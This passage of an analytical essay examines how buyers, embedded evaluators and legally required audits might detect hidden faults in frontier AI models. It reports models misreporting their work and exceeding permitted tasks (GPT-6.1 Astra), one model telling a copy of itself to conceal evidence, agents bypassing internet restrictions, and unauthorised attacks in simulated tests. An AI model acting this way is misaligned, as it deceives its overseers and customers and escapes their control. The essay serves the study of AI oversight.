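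However, a low rate of detected cheating may mean that training made the model less inclined to cheat, or that it made the model better at cheating without detection. METR raised this problem in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR wrote, it might become more worried, since they could have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had reported, for instance, that the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thinks ordinary tests before release cannot settle the question, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

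Nothing suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra's low score comes from concealment. But a buyer who reads the score cannot rule it out.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can find faults that buyers cannot see, so some faults may never reach the market. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do, without checking first.

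Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", the habit of giving up when a task gets difficult, in GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority. The model had become more useful for finishing long tasks but less honest and less cautious.

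A customer's trial might well have favoured the model. More tasks would have come back marked as finished, and the customer would have needed a full record of the model's actions to see that some of its reports were false. OpenAI had such records from its own tests and could compare them with the model's claims.

Customers seem unlikely to have prompted this decision. The announcement came two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and days after OpenAI had paused much of its work on its most capable models because an agent had bypassed its internet restrictions. Regulators and politicians were watching closely. Fear of losing business customers may have played a part, but the publicity from these incidents seems a likelier cause than anything buyers had found in a trial.

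OpenAI also set its own standard for release. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway. The institute had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the model may have realised it was in a simulation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and withheld its successor, and customers had no say in either decision.

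OpenAI planned to investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, after testing whether the model conceals obstacles that stop it from completing a task. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, found the new model intelligent but worse in many practical ways, and still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5. One user's opinion does not show that honesty training made the model less useful. But if it did, and other customers also found the model worse, OpenAI would be losing sales because it fixed a fault that they could not see.

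### Could outside auditors supply what buyers lack?

An outside auditor could in principle examine a model as closely as the successful teams did and publish the result. If the auditor had a 75 per cent chance of finding a fault of the kind in the earlier calculation, a clean audit would cut the buyer's suspicion from 10 per cent to about 2.7 per cent, as much as some 14,000 clean trial sessions would. If the chance were only 25 per cent, the suspicion would fall to just 7.7 per cent. Nobody knows the real detection rate for faults that arise by accident.

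Until recently most outside testers worked much as buyers do. They mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* by GovAI, an AI policy research centre. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for covert misbehaviour and sells its services as an evaluator, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but its point about timing is sound.

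In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic started with METR in October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

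The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, a question that has little to do with honesty. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check much of it.

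OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their tasks:

| Organisation | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour |
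| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after later training |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to addressing hidden dispositions. Its six-person team has four months to test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess.

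Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. The evaluators have short engagements and no access to Slack, where much of the company's internal discussion presumably happens. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who recently lost his job at OpenAI, recalled auditors negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised. OpenAI says it gives each evaluator what its task requires, and calls this a first phase. Still, the evaluators' access to training data and unreleased models goes well beyond what customers get.

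Buyers also have to ask whom the evaluators depend on. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October both were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. An evaluator with such a business tie has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than a non-profit with its own funding.

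Evaluators sometimes publish unwelcome findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report on the automation of AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's objections was that a survey of company staff was too small, and its questions too coarse, to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access five months later.

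Even an independent auditor has to rely on an immature science. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that worked on the Hugging Face investigation, says it is very difficult to learn much from safety tests about behaviour outside the tested settings. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes the AI Security Institute's 2025 complaint that many tests for covert misbehaviour relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. The institute was mainly criticising exaggerated claims of misbehaviour, but weak methods can also produce false reassurance.

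The new audits also seldom cover what an ordinary buyer wants to know. They are mostly about whether a company could lose control of its models, whereas a finance director wants to know how often an agent falsely claims to have checked an invoice, and how that compares with a rival's agent. These concerns overlap, since a model that hides its actions from its developer would probably hide them from a customer too. But evaluators with different assignments at different companies will not produce figures that a buyer can compare, as Gray Swan's can be. The testing behind AIUC-1, the insurance standard for AI agents, is closer to what buyers need, though it helps mainly with faults that a test can reproduce.

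### Audits that the law requires

Test findings change a model only if somebody has to act on them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led work on responsible AI at Meta, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

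The current arrangements are voluntary, so a developer that disliked its auditors could withdraw. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the leading AI companies to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI supports the bill. Illinois is due to require outside audits of developers from 2028.

Developers could not decline a legally required audit, and the requirement would also cover companies that have made no pledge. Whether the audit would find hidden dispositions depends on what the auditor must examine. An auditor with access to training records might find a planted objective like the one in Marks's experiment, but one who only checks that a company followed its written safety plan would find missing paperwork and not the objective. Buyers would benefit only if they could read the results in time, and an annual audit could go out of date as easily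 as an insurer's test.
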